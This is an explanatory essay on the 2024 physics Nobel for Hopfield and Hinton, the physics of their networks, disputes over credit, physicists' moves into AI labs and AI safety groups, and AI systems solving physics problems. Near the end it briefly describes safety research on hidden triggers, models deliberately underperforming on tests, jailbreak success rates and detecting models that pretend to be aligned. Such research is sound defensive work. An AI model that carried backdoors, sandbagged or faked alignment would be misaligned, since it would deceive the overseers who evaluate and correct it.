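Newspapers picked up the argument over credit in October 2024, when John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Hopfield, of Princeton University, is a physicist, while Hinton, of the University of Toronto, studied psychology and then artificial intelligence. Many physicists celebrated, but others complained that the prize had gone to computer science. The dispute is mostly about two networks from the 1980s.

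### Hopfield's memory

Hopfield's network of 1982 stores patterns and repairs damaged ones. In the version physicists usually study, each neuron is in state +1 or −1, like a spin in a magnet, and each pair of neurons has a weight. To store a pattern, multiply the states of the two neurons in each pair, which gives a weight of +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. This is a form of Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that repeated joint activity strengthens the connection between two brain cells. The network's energy is a sum over all pairs:

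E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

A network of four neurons can store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) if the weights between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 3 and 4 are +1 and the other four weights are −1. When the network is in the stored pattern, each of the six pairs contributes −1 to the energy, for a total of −6. If the first neuron flips, its three pairs contribute +1 each and the other three still contribute −1, so the energy rises to 0.

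To update a neuron, multiply every other neuron's state by the weight that connects them, add up the results and take the sign. For the first neuron, this gives

(1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3

The sum is positive, so the neuron returns to +1. The energy falls to −6 and the network has recovered the memory.

If the weights are the same in both directions, updating one neuron at a time never raises the energy, so the network always settles. It may settle on the wrong pattern, though, because the stored pattern's mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1) also has an energy of −6. If all four neurons start at −1, the network settles on the stored pattern when neuron 1 or 2 updates first, and on the mirror image when neuron 3 or 4 does.

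A network can store several patterns by adding the weights for each, but the patterns then interfere. In a network of 1,000 neurons, a neuron in a recalled memory receives an input of 999 towards its correct state, plus noise from the other memories. The noise is typically about 95 with 10 random memories and about 370 with 140. With 140 memories, the noise outweighs the correct input for about 0.4% of neurons, and their errors add to the noise that the other neurons receive.

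Hopfield estimated that the network would fail when it stored roughly 0.15 patterns per neuron. In the mid-1980s, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the replica method to calculate a limit of about 0.14. *Moving boundaries*, by the physicist William Bialek (2024), calls the failure a genuine phase transition. The order parameter is the overlap between the network's state and the stored pattern. In an infinitely large network, the overlap is close to 1 below the limit and about 0 above it.

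### Boltzmann machines

Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, who had done his doctorate under Hopfield, turned this memory into a network that learns. They began by adding a temperature, T. In the example above, returning the first neuron to +1 lowers the energy by 6. The neuron now makes this change with probability 1/(1 + e^(−6/T)), which is 99.8% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 6. Because the energy sometimes rises, the network can escape from a poor minimum. If it runs long enough, the frequencies of its states follow the Boltzmann distribution, so it can generate new patterns as well as recall old ones.

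They also added hidden neurons, which are not part of the data. Suppose the data is represented by three neurons whose states always multiply to +1, so any two determine the third. Any two of them agree half the time, so weights between pairs can't capture the rule. A network without hidden neurons would produce all eight patterns equally often, although only four are correct. If one hidden neuron is connected to all three with suitable weights and biases, the network can produce the correct four almost every time.

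As Hinton (2024) explained in *Boltzmann Machines*, his Nobel lecture, learning alternates between a "wake" phase and a "sleep" phase. In the wake phase, the visible neurons hold a training example while the hidden ones settle. In the sleep phase, all the neurons run freely. Each weight then changes in proportion to

p(wake) − p(sleep)

where p is how often the two neurons it connects are on together. If that is 30% of the time in the wake phase and 10% in the sleep phase, the weight goes up. On average, these changes make the patterns the network generates more like the training data.

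The rule comes directly from the Boltzmann distribution, but it is very slow because the network must settle in both phases before every weight change. Restricted Boltzmann machines, which Mehta and Schwab later compared to renormalization, have no connections between hidden neurons, so they settle in a single step in the wake phase. Hinton found a shortcut for the sleep phase. In 2006 he and his colleagues stacked these machines to find good starting weights for deep networks, which they then trained by the usual method.

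### The committee's reasons

The Nobel committee made its case in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). It noted that Hopfield's update rule has the same form as the Weiss molecular field, which describes how the atoms in a magnet line up, and that his energy formula is the one physicists use for magnets. It said the prize recognized research that used this connection to advance neural networks.

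The committee also described at length how neural networks have helped physicists, for example in the search for the Higgs boson and in making an image of the Milky Way from neutrinos. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024), the committee's chair, Ellen Moons, emphasized uses such as developing new materials.

These arguments are separate, and the one from usefulness is weaker. Most of the networks physicists use for such work are feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. They learn by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how the network's error changes with each weight. The committee credited Hinton and two colleagues with showing in 1986 what backpropagation could do, but the method owes little to the physics of magnets. The committee also conceded that the Boltzmann machine initially had limited practical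 use. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, the psychologist Gary Marcus found it unclear what Hinton had won for, or how that work had advanced physics.

However, Nobel Prizes have rewarded usefulness before. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* that earlier prizes had rewarded good engineering, including lasers and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

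### Subject or method

Critics replied that the work was not physics. The astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard wrote on X that it was "hard to see that this is a physics discovery" and guessed that the committee had fallen for AI hype. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said the research was computer science, and regretted that physicists had lost their one day a year of public attention. Geoff Webb, a computer scientist quoted in Cosmos' *Did the physics Nobel committee get swept up in the AI hype?*, agreed that AI was not part of physics and thought the award showed how poorly the disciplines of the early twentieth century fit modern research.

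Hinton suspected a prank when the call came from Sweden, and some of his later remarks supported the critics. "I am not a physicist," he said in Fortune's *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024), adding that a Nobel Prize in computer science would be nice. Two months later, in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he described himself as really a psychologist trying to understand the brain.

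Hopfield takes the opposite view, and called his Nobel lecture *Physics is a point of view* (Hopfield, 2024). In an earlier essay that Bialek quotes, he wrote that he had never defined physics by its subject, and that atoms, bicycles and washing machines all suited someone who wanted to take things apart and understand them quantitatively. Bialek adds that physicists have often disowned new fields and later accepted them. Some once mocked the study of solids as "squalid state physics".

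In *John Wettlaufer and Hans Hansson on the 2024 Nobel Prize* (2024), the two former committee members defended the award as a prize for work on emergence. They quoted Hopfield's 1982 paper, in which he asked whether memory might arise from many simple neurons as magnetic domains arise from many atoms. In *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (Physics Today, 2024), the Munich physicist Leo van Hemmen called the Hopfield model "excellent physics by itself".

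In a letter titled *NERDS clarify AI's Physics Nobel*, Szell, Ma and Sinatra (2024) recalled an earlier study of which papers cite which. The study had placed Hopfield's paper among 3.2 million papers in non-physics journals that were indistinguishable, by their citations, from papers in physics journals. Belonging to such a large group is not much of a distinction, and the letter gives no such result for Hinton's work.

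Hopfield suggests that physics is the habit of taking things apart and measuring them, but that definition would also include much of chemistry and engineering. A stricter test is whether physics contributed more than a borrowed equation. The Hopfield network clearly passes, because its energy function shows that it settles into a stable state and spin glass theory gives its storage limit. The Boltzmann machine also passes, since its learning rule depends on the Boltzmann distribution. Backpropagation fails, although it matters far more to the machine learning that the prize citation mentions.

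Some physicists care more about who will explain AI than about which field it came from. Lenka Zdeborová repeated to Scientific American her view that studying machine learning requires a physicist's way of thinking. That could be true even if none of the prizewinning work were physics, because scientists can study things that other fields created.

### Who had the idea first

Many people in Japan were frustrated for a different reason. An editorial in the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* declared that Japanese researchers should also have won, according to The Conversation's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* (2024). The strongest candidate was Shun-ichi Amari, a mathematical engineer who in 1972 published a network that stores patterns as correlations between neurons and recalls them when given similar ones.

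The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made the harshest version of the complaint. In March 2025 he replied to *IAIFI Research Panel* (Bradford, 2025), an announcement of a discussion about the award, and called the award a Nobel Prize for plagiarism. He wrote that Hopfield had republished Amari's network ten years later without citing the 1972 paper, although Hopfield cited two later papers by Amari on another topic. He also said that Hinton and his colleagues had ignored work from the 1960s on training deep networks, by Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Ukraine and by Amari in Japan. He wanted them to cite other work too, including his own from 1991.

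Stephen Grossberg, in *Some scientific history that I experienced*, complained that both laureates had won for models they did not discover. Schmidhuber supports part of this, noting that Grossberg and Michael Cohen published an energy-like function for a network with continuous values in 1983, a year before Hopfield's version.

Schmidhuber has a good case about the missing citation. Amari confirmed the facts in the interview *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks* (Science Portal), saying that an identical model had already appeared in Japan and that he did not know what mistake had led Hopfield to cite the wrong papers. But a missing citation doesn't show that Hopfield copied anything. Schmidhuber allows that the plagiarism may have been unintentional at first, though the word usually implies intent.

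Schmidhuber credits Hopfield with analysing the storage capacity and with an energy function for neurons that update one at a time, whereas the neurons in Amari's model update all at once. This difference matters for the theory, though Schmidhuber considers it unimportant in practice. Suppose two neurons with a weight of +1 between them start in opposite states. If they update together, each copies the other and they swap states forever, but if they update one at a time, they agree after a single step. Hopfield's one-at-a-time updates guaranteed that the energy would never rise, which let physicists treat the network as a spin glass.

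Schmidhuber also traces the design back to Lenz and Ising's model of a magnet. That model doesn't learn, so it hardly reduces the credit due to Amari or Hopfield. If anything, it supports the view that the prize was for physics.

The committee did cite Amari's 1972 paper, along with five other early works, but in a single sentence that doesn't explain what any of them contributed. It was clearer about backpropagation, saying that Hinton and his colleagues had reinvented a method others had used before. Bialek responds to such disputes by saying that several origin stories can be true at once, because different communities reach the same idea by different routes. That is fair as history, but it doesn't settle whom a prize should name.

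Amari was more generous than his defenders and welcomed the award in *Comment from Dr. Shun-ichi Amari* (Amari, 2024), two days after the announcement. He credited Hopfield with attracting many theoretical physicists to the field, and said that physics, once the study of the laws of matter, now included the laws of information. He had considered writing that the research had its origins in Japan, but wrote "in Japan as well" out of respect for earlier Americans such as Frank Rosenblatt.

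Hinton himself thought Sejnowski could easily have been the third laureate, which the rules would have allowed. The two had contributed equally to the Boltzmann machine, and in the 1980s they agreed to split the money if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for it. Sejnowski, who began as a physicist, refused his share because the award also covered later work. They used the money to set up a prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with unusual theories of the brain.

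### What language models inherited

Today's language models use very little of either network directly. Schmidhuber calls both irrelevant to modern AI, and Bialek, who admires Hopfield's work, agrees that language models are very far from them. Hinton compared stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines to an enzyme, which speeds up a reaction without being part of the product. He says the stacks made deep learning work better between 2006 and 2011, and that researchers then found other ways to choose starting weights.

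It is uncertain whether deep learning needed Boltzmann machines. Graham Taylor, a former student of Hinton's, told Physics Today that faster chips might have made deep networks practical anyway, but that excitement about Boltzmann machines had brought in new students and ideas. Bialek accepts that ChatGPT might have appeared without Hopfield or Boltzmann networks, though they were part of the history that led to it.

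Hopfield's later work provides a closer connection. In 2016 he and Dmitry Krotov changed the energy function so that a network could store many more patterns. The original energy depends on the square of the overlap between the network's state and each stored pattern. With 1,000 neurons, a perfect match has an overlap of 1,000 and a random pattern typically about 32. Squaring makes the match count 1,000 times as much as the random pattern, while cubing makes it count about 32,000 times as much. Cubing therefore makes interference from other patterns much weaker, and the number of patterns the network can store grows as the square of the number of neurons. With an exponential instead of a power, the number grows exponentially.

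In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one update of this exponential kind of continuous network has the same form as attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. Attention scores each earlier token by how relevant it is to the current one, then uses exponentials to turn the scores into weights. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become weights of about 87%, 12% and 2%. The modern Hopfield network weights its stored patterns the same way.

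Amari said that large models now use a generalized associative memory as their attention mechanism. This is mathematically reasonable but misleading as history, because engineers developed attention for machine translation and published the transformer three years before Ramsauer's paper. The stored patterns also differ, since a Hopfield network keeps its memories in its weights, whereas attention retrieves information from the text the model is processing.

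## How physicists moved into AI laboratories and safety research

By the time Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024, dozens of physicists had already left physics for AI companies. Good counts are hard to find because surveys of physics graduates usually group jobs into sectors too broad to identify AI laboratories. The best-known figures come from interviews with the heads of a single company, Anthropic.

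### Counting physicists at Anthropic

In August 2023 Dario Amodei guessed that there might be 30 or 40 physicists at Anthropic (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*). He didn't give the size of the staff, but six months later his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company had 350 people, up from 100 or 150 when it chose the written principles it uses to train Claude (Stanford eCorner, *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI*, 2024). Thirty to 40 physicists would be 20–27% of a staff of 150 and 9–11% of a staff of 350. The share in August 2023 was probably somewhere in between.

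The Chinese journalist Zhou Xiangyue (周享玥, 2026) writes in *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* ("This generation of AI leaders all studied physics") that Daniela Amodei once said two-thirds of Anthropic's first 15 or so employees had physics doctorates, but the article doesn't say which interview this came from. That would be about ten people. If the 15 included the seven founders, of whom Dario Amodei named three as physicists, then about seven of the other eight must have had physics doctorates too.

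The two-thirds figure is possible, because the founders hired people they knew. But Daniela Amodei has elsewhere described a more mixed early staff. In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), when the company had about 35 people, she listed software engineers, machine learning researchers and former academics in physics, ethics and neuroscience. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic* (January 2026), she recalled political scientists, ethicists and biologists but didn't mention physicists. The two-thirds figure is hearsay until someone finds the original interview.

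If both figures are right, the number of physicists at Anthropic grew while their share of the staff shrank. Fortune reported that the company had 2,500 employees in 2026, so a guess from 2023 can't be used to estimate the current make-up of its staff.

### Why they left physics

Jared Kaplan already had a secure post as a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University when he began to spend part of his time on machine learning in early 2018. Zhou reports that he came to physics because, as a boy, he wanted to know whether anyone could build a faster-than-light spacecraft. He wrote his Harvard thesis on holography, the idea that a theory of gravity can be equivalent to a theory without gravity in one dimension fewer. According to Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, he spent the first 15 years of his career as an academic physicist. He worked on particle physics, cosmology and string theory,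 and grew frustrated at how slowly these fields were moving. He is still an associate professor at Johns Hopkins, alongside his work at Anthropic.

Kaplan gave a shorter explanation in Anthropic's *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders, saying he "got bored" and wanted to spend more time with his friends. One of those friends, Amodei, recalled that he never made an explicit pitch but kept showing Kaplan results from AI models until Kaplan agreed that the models weren't limited to one kind of task. Kaplan says that physics taught him to look for the largest trends and describe them precisely, as he did with the scaling laws.

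Sam McCandlish also started in machine learning in 2018, when he joined OpenAI after a Stanford doctorate on quantum gravity and holography. His work with Kaplan on scaling laws did not require either subject.

Amodei had left physics for biology long before. He was a graduate student in theoretical physics at Princeton when his father died of a rare illness in 2006. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, the shock turned him towards research on human disease. He joined the laboratory of the neuroscientist Michael Berry, which studied how cells in the retina process images. The laboratory had no good way to record many cells at once, so he built an electrode array to do it. He then looked for signs of cancer in proteins as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Early results in deep learning persuaded him that AI was starting to work, and he went to Baidu in late 2014,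 to Google within a year, and to OpenAI in 2016.

He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that what he noticed about scale at Baidu was almost "beginner's luck", because he tried the simplest experiments without knowing that others weren't doing the same. He doesn't credit physics with it. He thought the job had helped, because Baidu wanted the best possible speech recognition and had plenty of data and chips, whereas a postdoctoral researcher is supposed to come up with something clever and new.

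This group's move into AI was also a move into safety research. One of the founders recalled in *Building Anthropic* that the scaling work at OpenAI belonged to the safety team Amodei had started. They thought people would take safety more seriously if the team could forecast where AI was going. Other physicists came to safety research by different routes. Adam Jermyn left astrophysics and joined Anthropic's interpretability team, and Paul Riechers, who worked on the belief-state experiments, co-founded the safety research organisation Simplex.

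Yao Shunyu, a younger physicist, explained his move to AI in *My infant year as an AI researcher*. He thought theoretical physics had gone too long without new experiments, so physicists had no objective way to settle disagreements or judge which work was important. He wanted a field with more opportunities for young people and considered quantum computing, but thought it needed better hardware before it could progress. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, after two weeks as a postdoc at Berkeley, according to Zhou.

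AI research reminded Yao of the study of heat in the seventeenth century. Nobody knew what heat was then, but careful experiments still produced Boyle's law, and he saw scaling laws as the same kind of progress. He moved to Google DeepMind in September 2025. He said that Anthropic's public statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave, and that he couldn't disclose most of his other reasons.

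Zhou reports that Misha Laskin had a similar complaint about physics. Laskin had become an expert in a very narrow field, where he might have to wait decades to find out whether his work mattered. He was finishing a doctorate in theoretical physics at the University of Chicago when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He retrained in deep learning, worked at DeepMind, and co-founded Reflection AI in 2024.

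These people disliked the slow pace of their fields and the uncertainty about whether their results meant anything. None of them left because they couldn't find work in physics. Kaplan was a professor, and Yao had just started a new post. The academic job market may matter more for physicists who never got such positions, but journalists seldom interview them.

### Recruiting physicists

Some of the migration was deliberate. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that funds AI safety research, spoke with Kaplan about encouraging physicists to work on AI, especially on reducing its risks. They discussed whether to approach early-career or established physicists, and considered a conference, research grants and a summer programme for undergraduates. The published summary of the conversation lists these ideas but isn't evidence that any of them brought a physicist into the field.

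Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he and his Anthropic co-founders Kaplan and McCandlish were able to hire other physicists because they knew many of them. The company also had a residency programme for people with strong technical backgrounds outside machine learning. When Daniela Amodei described it to the Future of Life Institute, she mentioned "recovering physicists", neuroscientists and computational biologists. Staff taught each other short courses in subjects they knew well, such as transformers. According to Zhou, Anthropic called its scheme for attracting and retraining physicists the "Physicist Pipeline".

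Patel asked whether Anthropic was drawing in people who would otherwise have gone into finance, and who might later leave to start AI companies. Amodei agreed that it was, to some extent. But he said that physicists had gone into finance when it was fashionable and were now going into machine learning for the same reason, so most of them would have come anyway. This is a plausible explanation for the number of physicists moving into AI, and it implies that fashion explains more of the migration than any special fit between AI and physics.

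### Is the training special?

Patel suggested to Amodei that some methods from physics, such as effective theory, might have carried over to AI. Amodei said that physicists learn quickly, that machine learning didn't yet have much depth to learn, and that the founders had physicist friends. He didn't name any methods that had carried over. Much the same reasons could apply to mathematicians at a company founded by mathematicians.

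The quick learning he describes is hard to separate from selection for ability. Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* records that Kaplan and Amodei both held Hertz Fellowships, a competitive American award for doctoral students, from 2005 and 2007 respectively. Zhou repeats a story from Parag Mallick, who supervised Amodei's cancer research, that Amodei arrived knowing almost nothing about cancer and caught up by spending his weekends reading every published paper on a topic. Someone who can do that would probably have done well in AI after a degree in almost any technical subject. To isolate the effect of physics, a laboratory would have to compare its physicists with equally able mathematicians and engineers.

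People without physics degrees have also led much of the work. Chris Olah, whom Daniela Amodei calls the pioneer of interpretability, has no university degree, and Neel Nanda studied mathematics. Even on scaling, Dario Amodei says the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever convinced him that the pattern he had seen in speech recognition was general. In 2022, Anthropic's greatest skill shortage was in engineering.

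One of the founders suggested a less flattering explanation in *Building Anthropic*, that physicists are "very arrogant" and so take on very ambitious projects. Another had found AI researchers so discouraged by the field's past failures that they hardly dared to have big ideas. Physicists' confidence could therefore be an advantage, although any confident outsider would have it too. It could also explain some of the overclaiming, since people who are willing to announce a law of intelligence will sometimes announce a wrong one.

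The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on physicists who moved into AI and did poorly. Suppose a laboratory hires 40 physicists and 40 other scientists, and 30 of each do well. A physics background made no difference, but anyone who looks only for successful physicists will find 30 of them, each with a plausible account of how physics helped. Amodei said that physicists contribute quickly "in most cases", so presumably some did not, but he didn't say how many.

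Kaplan makes the most convincing claim that something from physics carried over into AI, because his 2020 work closely resembles what he says physics taught him. Ability, timing and friends are enough to explain the other careers.

### AI takes over the calculations

Since 2025, AI has also begun to change the field these people left. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* tested models on 57 new problems and found that they could solve few of the research-level ones. In October 2026, *TheoPhysEval*, by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, tested models on 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each of which a leading expert could typically solve within about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with no human help, at an average cost of about $2.30, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access, both solved 46.

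One problem is to calculate the Page time of a model black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come out of it. The physicist Suvrat Raju, who helped organise the test, had published a paper with a similar calculation in five dimensions, but the problem required four. One of that paper's authors took about a day to adapt the calculation, and other experts would have needed several days.

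Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Astra at first scored nearly 90%. The organisers then gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. It identified mistakes in the human solutions instead, and the experts checked and confirmed them. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it nearly always finds something.

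Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result by known methods. They ran each agent only once and marked only the final answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also marked the intermediate steps in *PHYRD*, and the scores were lower. Without outside sources, five models solved between 19% and 74% of the problems that change a theory's assumptions and require the model to work out the consequences. Most models completed more problems when they had tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left gaps in their arguments. The two teams used different problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but an agent can clearly reach the right number without a complete argument for it.

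AI already saves working physicists a lot of time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Demonstrates AI’s Capacity for Frontier Theoretical Physics* reports that Matthew Schwartz of Harvard finished a theory paper in two weeks instead of the usual year by supervising Claude Opus 4.5. But students may be worse off. Some of the test problems would until recently have made good first research projects, and Chandra and colleagues think supervisors should now assign such problems only as exercises. Beginners therefore have fewer chances to get an original result while learning.

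This could drive more young physicists out of the field. Faster calculation also doesn't address the shortage of experiments that Yao complained of. But Kagan-Kans suggests that AI may free physicists to spend more time on concepts, which might persuade some to stay. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

It is also unclear whether AI laboratories will want as many physicists as before. Amodei hired them because they could pick up an unfamiliar technical field quickly, and an agent that can adapt an unfamiliar calculation for a few dollars has much the same advantage. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are weak at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the original proves too hard. If they are right, a physicist who is good at asking simple questions, as Kaplan was in 2020, would still be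 useful to a laboratory, and much more useful than one who is mainly good at long calculations.

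## Institutions for the physics of learning and their work on AI safety

Physicists who want to study AI without joining a company can now choose among several university programmes that treat neural networks as a new subject for physics and AI safety organisations that have sought out physicists.

### Universities and summer schools

In August 2025 the Simons Foundation, a New York charity that funds basic science, launched the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation. Its director is Surya Ganguli, the Stanford physicist who worked with Saxe and McClelland on linear networks that learn in steps. The 17 principal investigators include Lenka Zdeborová, Yann LeCun, Yasaman Bahri and Maissam Barkeshli. They want to find out how large networks learn, compute, scale, reason and imagine. The foundation will provide up to $2 million a year for four years and may extend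 the collaboration by three. Split evenly, that is at most about $118,000 a year per investigator, including overheads, which might pay for one junior researcher.

The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), led by MIT, is older and has more money. The US National Science Foundation started it in 2020 and renewed it in 2026 for five more years, raising its budget from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. IAIFI says it has produced more than 300 peer-reviewed papers. Much of its work uses AI to do physics, for example to sort collisions at the Large Hadron Collider as they happen. In its next phase, it wants to do more "physics of AI", using physics to understand and improve AI. Eight postdoctoral fellows have finished its programme. Three became professors, and some of the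 others went to AI companies and startups. Nearly 600 people applied for about 100 places at its 2026 summer school.

Physicists also met at shorter events. The Aspen Center for Physics in Colorado held a winter conference on machine learning in 2019, and Zdeborová and Florent Krzakala ran a summer school at Les Houches in the French Alps in 2022. In 2023, Bahri, Cengiz Pehlevan and Haim Sompolinsky organised a programme called *Deep Learning from the Perspective of Physics and Neuroscience* at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. Its description is mostly about the brain, which the organisers hoped a theory of deep learning would help to explain. Companies have set up groups too. NTT Research, an American laboratory owned by the Japanese telecoms company NTT, started a Physics of Artificial Intelligence group in 2025 under the physicist Hidenori Tanaka, partly to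 make AI more trustworthy.

### Safety organisations that recruit physicists

PIBBSS, which published the renormalization roadmap in 2025, is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. It first hired affiliates to try out ideas from physics. In 2026 it made several of them leaders of a research division, which its *Introducing PIRAMID* describes. Dmitry Vaintrob leads a team on learning theory, Andrew Mack leads one on interpretability tools, and Ari Brill leads one on artificial data.

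The teams are meant to check one another's work. Vaintrob's team predicts what a network will learn from Brill's artificial data, whose hierarchy the teams already know, and Mack's team tries to recover what the network learned. The division wants to turn the artificial data into a public benchmark within a year. It also plans to try its tools on practical problems, such as finding hidden triggers in a model or catching a model that deliberately does badly on a test. Its grants come from the UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. PrincInt concedes that fully reverse-engineering an AI system is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, but considers it a good target.

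Timaeus, the organisation built around singular learning theory, started in 2023 with a $142,000 grant. Two of its three core members, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, had master's degrees in theoretical physics, and the third had a background in mathematics. They acknowledged the strongest objection to their plan, which was that nobody knew how common phase transitions are in training or whether they are a useful target for alignment.

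In 2026 the leaders of Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found a much larger nonprofit, Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Resolution hopes to raise $100–150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Even $100 million would be more than 12 times the most that the Simons Collaboration can receive in its first four years.

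Resolution's founders think the two groups can fill gaps in each other's work. Singular learning theory might show when in training to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for. The British researchers work on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise an AI system whose work people can't easily check, such as having two systems debate in front of a judge. Their work could specify the behaviour to aim for, but debate helps only if training can reach its safe outcomes, and a theory of learning might show whether it can. The founders admit that all their projects could fail.

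Simplex, which ran the belief-state experiments, draws on both physics and neuroscience. Its co-founder Paul Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics, and his co-founder, Adam Shai, has a doctorate from Caltech and spent years studying the brain. PIBBSS lists their first result among the products of its affiliate programme, so PIBBSS helped to start Simplex. Simplex (2025) reports that it is growing with money from the Astera Institute, a private funder of science.

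The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, wants to hire theoretical physicists, though it is not a physics organisation. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor with a background in statistical physics describes two weeks there. Mike Winer, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had invited the visitor. The staff gave the visitor small problems suited to that background, and much of the daily work was arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

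ARC's main idea is that researchers should be able to learn at least as much about a model by analysing its mechanism as by running it on samples. Sampling can't rule out very rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million inputs without a failure. A model that passed this test could still fail a thousand times a day if it were used a billion times a day. Showing that the failure rate is below 10^−30 would take about 3 × 10^30 inputs, or 95 trillion years at a billion inputs a second.

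Analyzing the mechanism might be faster. Suppose a disaster requires three separate conditions inside the network, each with a probability below 10^−10. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is below 10^−30. But if whatever triggers one condition always triggers the other two, the chance could be as high as 10^−10, which is 10^20 times higher. Physicists have a lot of practice judging when they can treat things as independent, and the spin-glass theory of neural networks shows how badly wrong the results can be when they misjudge it.

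### A hackathon and a workshop

In July 2025 Apart Research, which runs research competitions, joined PIBBSS and Timaeus in holding a weekend hackathon for physicists. Most people took part remotely, and prizes totalled $2,000. The organisers warned participants that words such as "universality" might not carry over from physics to AI. The page for the Singapore site, *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, advertised that participants would join more than 100 physicists with doctorates or similar training, which is a promotional figure rather than an attendance count.

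The third-place project, *'Aha moments' during reinforcement learning* (2025), tracked the local learning coefficient while a model was trained on algebra problems of increasing difficulty. Sudden changes in the model's reward came with peaks in the coefficient. Looking for this link is sensible, but a weekend's work can't show whether a developer could use the coefficient to get any warning before the reward changed.

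After a first workshop in October 2025, PrincInt held a more ambitious event in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 13 to 17 April 2026. Attendance was free, according to PrincInt's *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*. The organiser wrote for PrincInt that the participants included physicists, interpretability researchers, mathematicians, neuroscientists and machine learning theorists. Jamie Simon presented learning mechanics, and Noa Rubin taught a tutorial on mean-field theory.

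Two of the talks applied physics directly to safety problems. Indranil Halder of Harvard used a spin-glass model to work out how the chance of a successful jailbreak grows with the number of attempts. If every attempt independently had a 1% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time, but the real figure can be lower because some requests are much harder than others. Halder compared the theory with several realistic kinds of attack.

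Gaia Grosso of IAIFI presented a method from particle physics for finding rare signals without knowing in advance what they look like. Physicists use it because a new particle may appear in only a few collisions out of a vast number. Grosso's group wants to use it to detect unusual internal states in a language model, such as those of a model pretending to be aligned. The method is a welcome exception among physics methods in interpretability, most of which average over rare events.

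The organiser said there were too many talks and that many discussion sessions turned into seminars, which she blamed on her failure to make each participant's role clear. Many participants knew only part of what safety research covers and were new to one another's work, so they spent the week explaining the basics and had less time to choose problems to work on together. Holding both workshops in the United States had kept many people away, so she planned the next for Europe or the UK in autumn 2026, with far fewer talks. She was encouraged that many academics said they would like to collaborate or change direction. People often say that at the end of a good week, though, and the number who have done so a year later would be a better measure.

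### How much of the academic work concerns safety

In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) writes of a "fierce urgency" to understand AI so that people can build trustworthy systems aligned with human needs. He worries that AI still makes mistakes no person would make, and he has co-written papers on images that fool classifiers and on text that tricks a language model into giving better grades. In *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, he doubts that anyone has found the best way to give language models human values.

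The Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* gives abstracts of all eight talks at the collaboration's annual meeting in September 2026, and neither safety nor alignment comes up in any of them. The meeting's stated aim was better, more efficient and more robust AI. Robustness is at least close to safety, but the talks were about how networks learn, what they represent and how to train them.

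Some of this work could matter for safety anyway. In a talk, Andrew Saxe asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes better use of those it got from pre-training. In a simplified model that he can solve, pre-training sets a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. But he also trained transformers on an artificial grammar, where he knew exactly what they had seen, and reinforcement learning let them solve problems that had been almost impossible after pre-training. They first got better at single steps and then learned to combine several steps into one. The experiment suggests that a model tested for dangerous abilities after pre-training could still gain new ones later.

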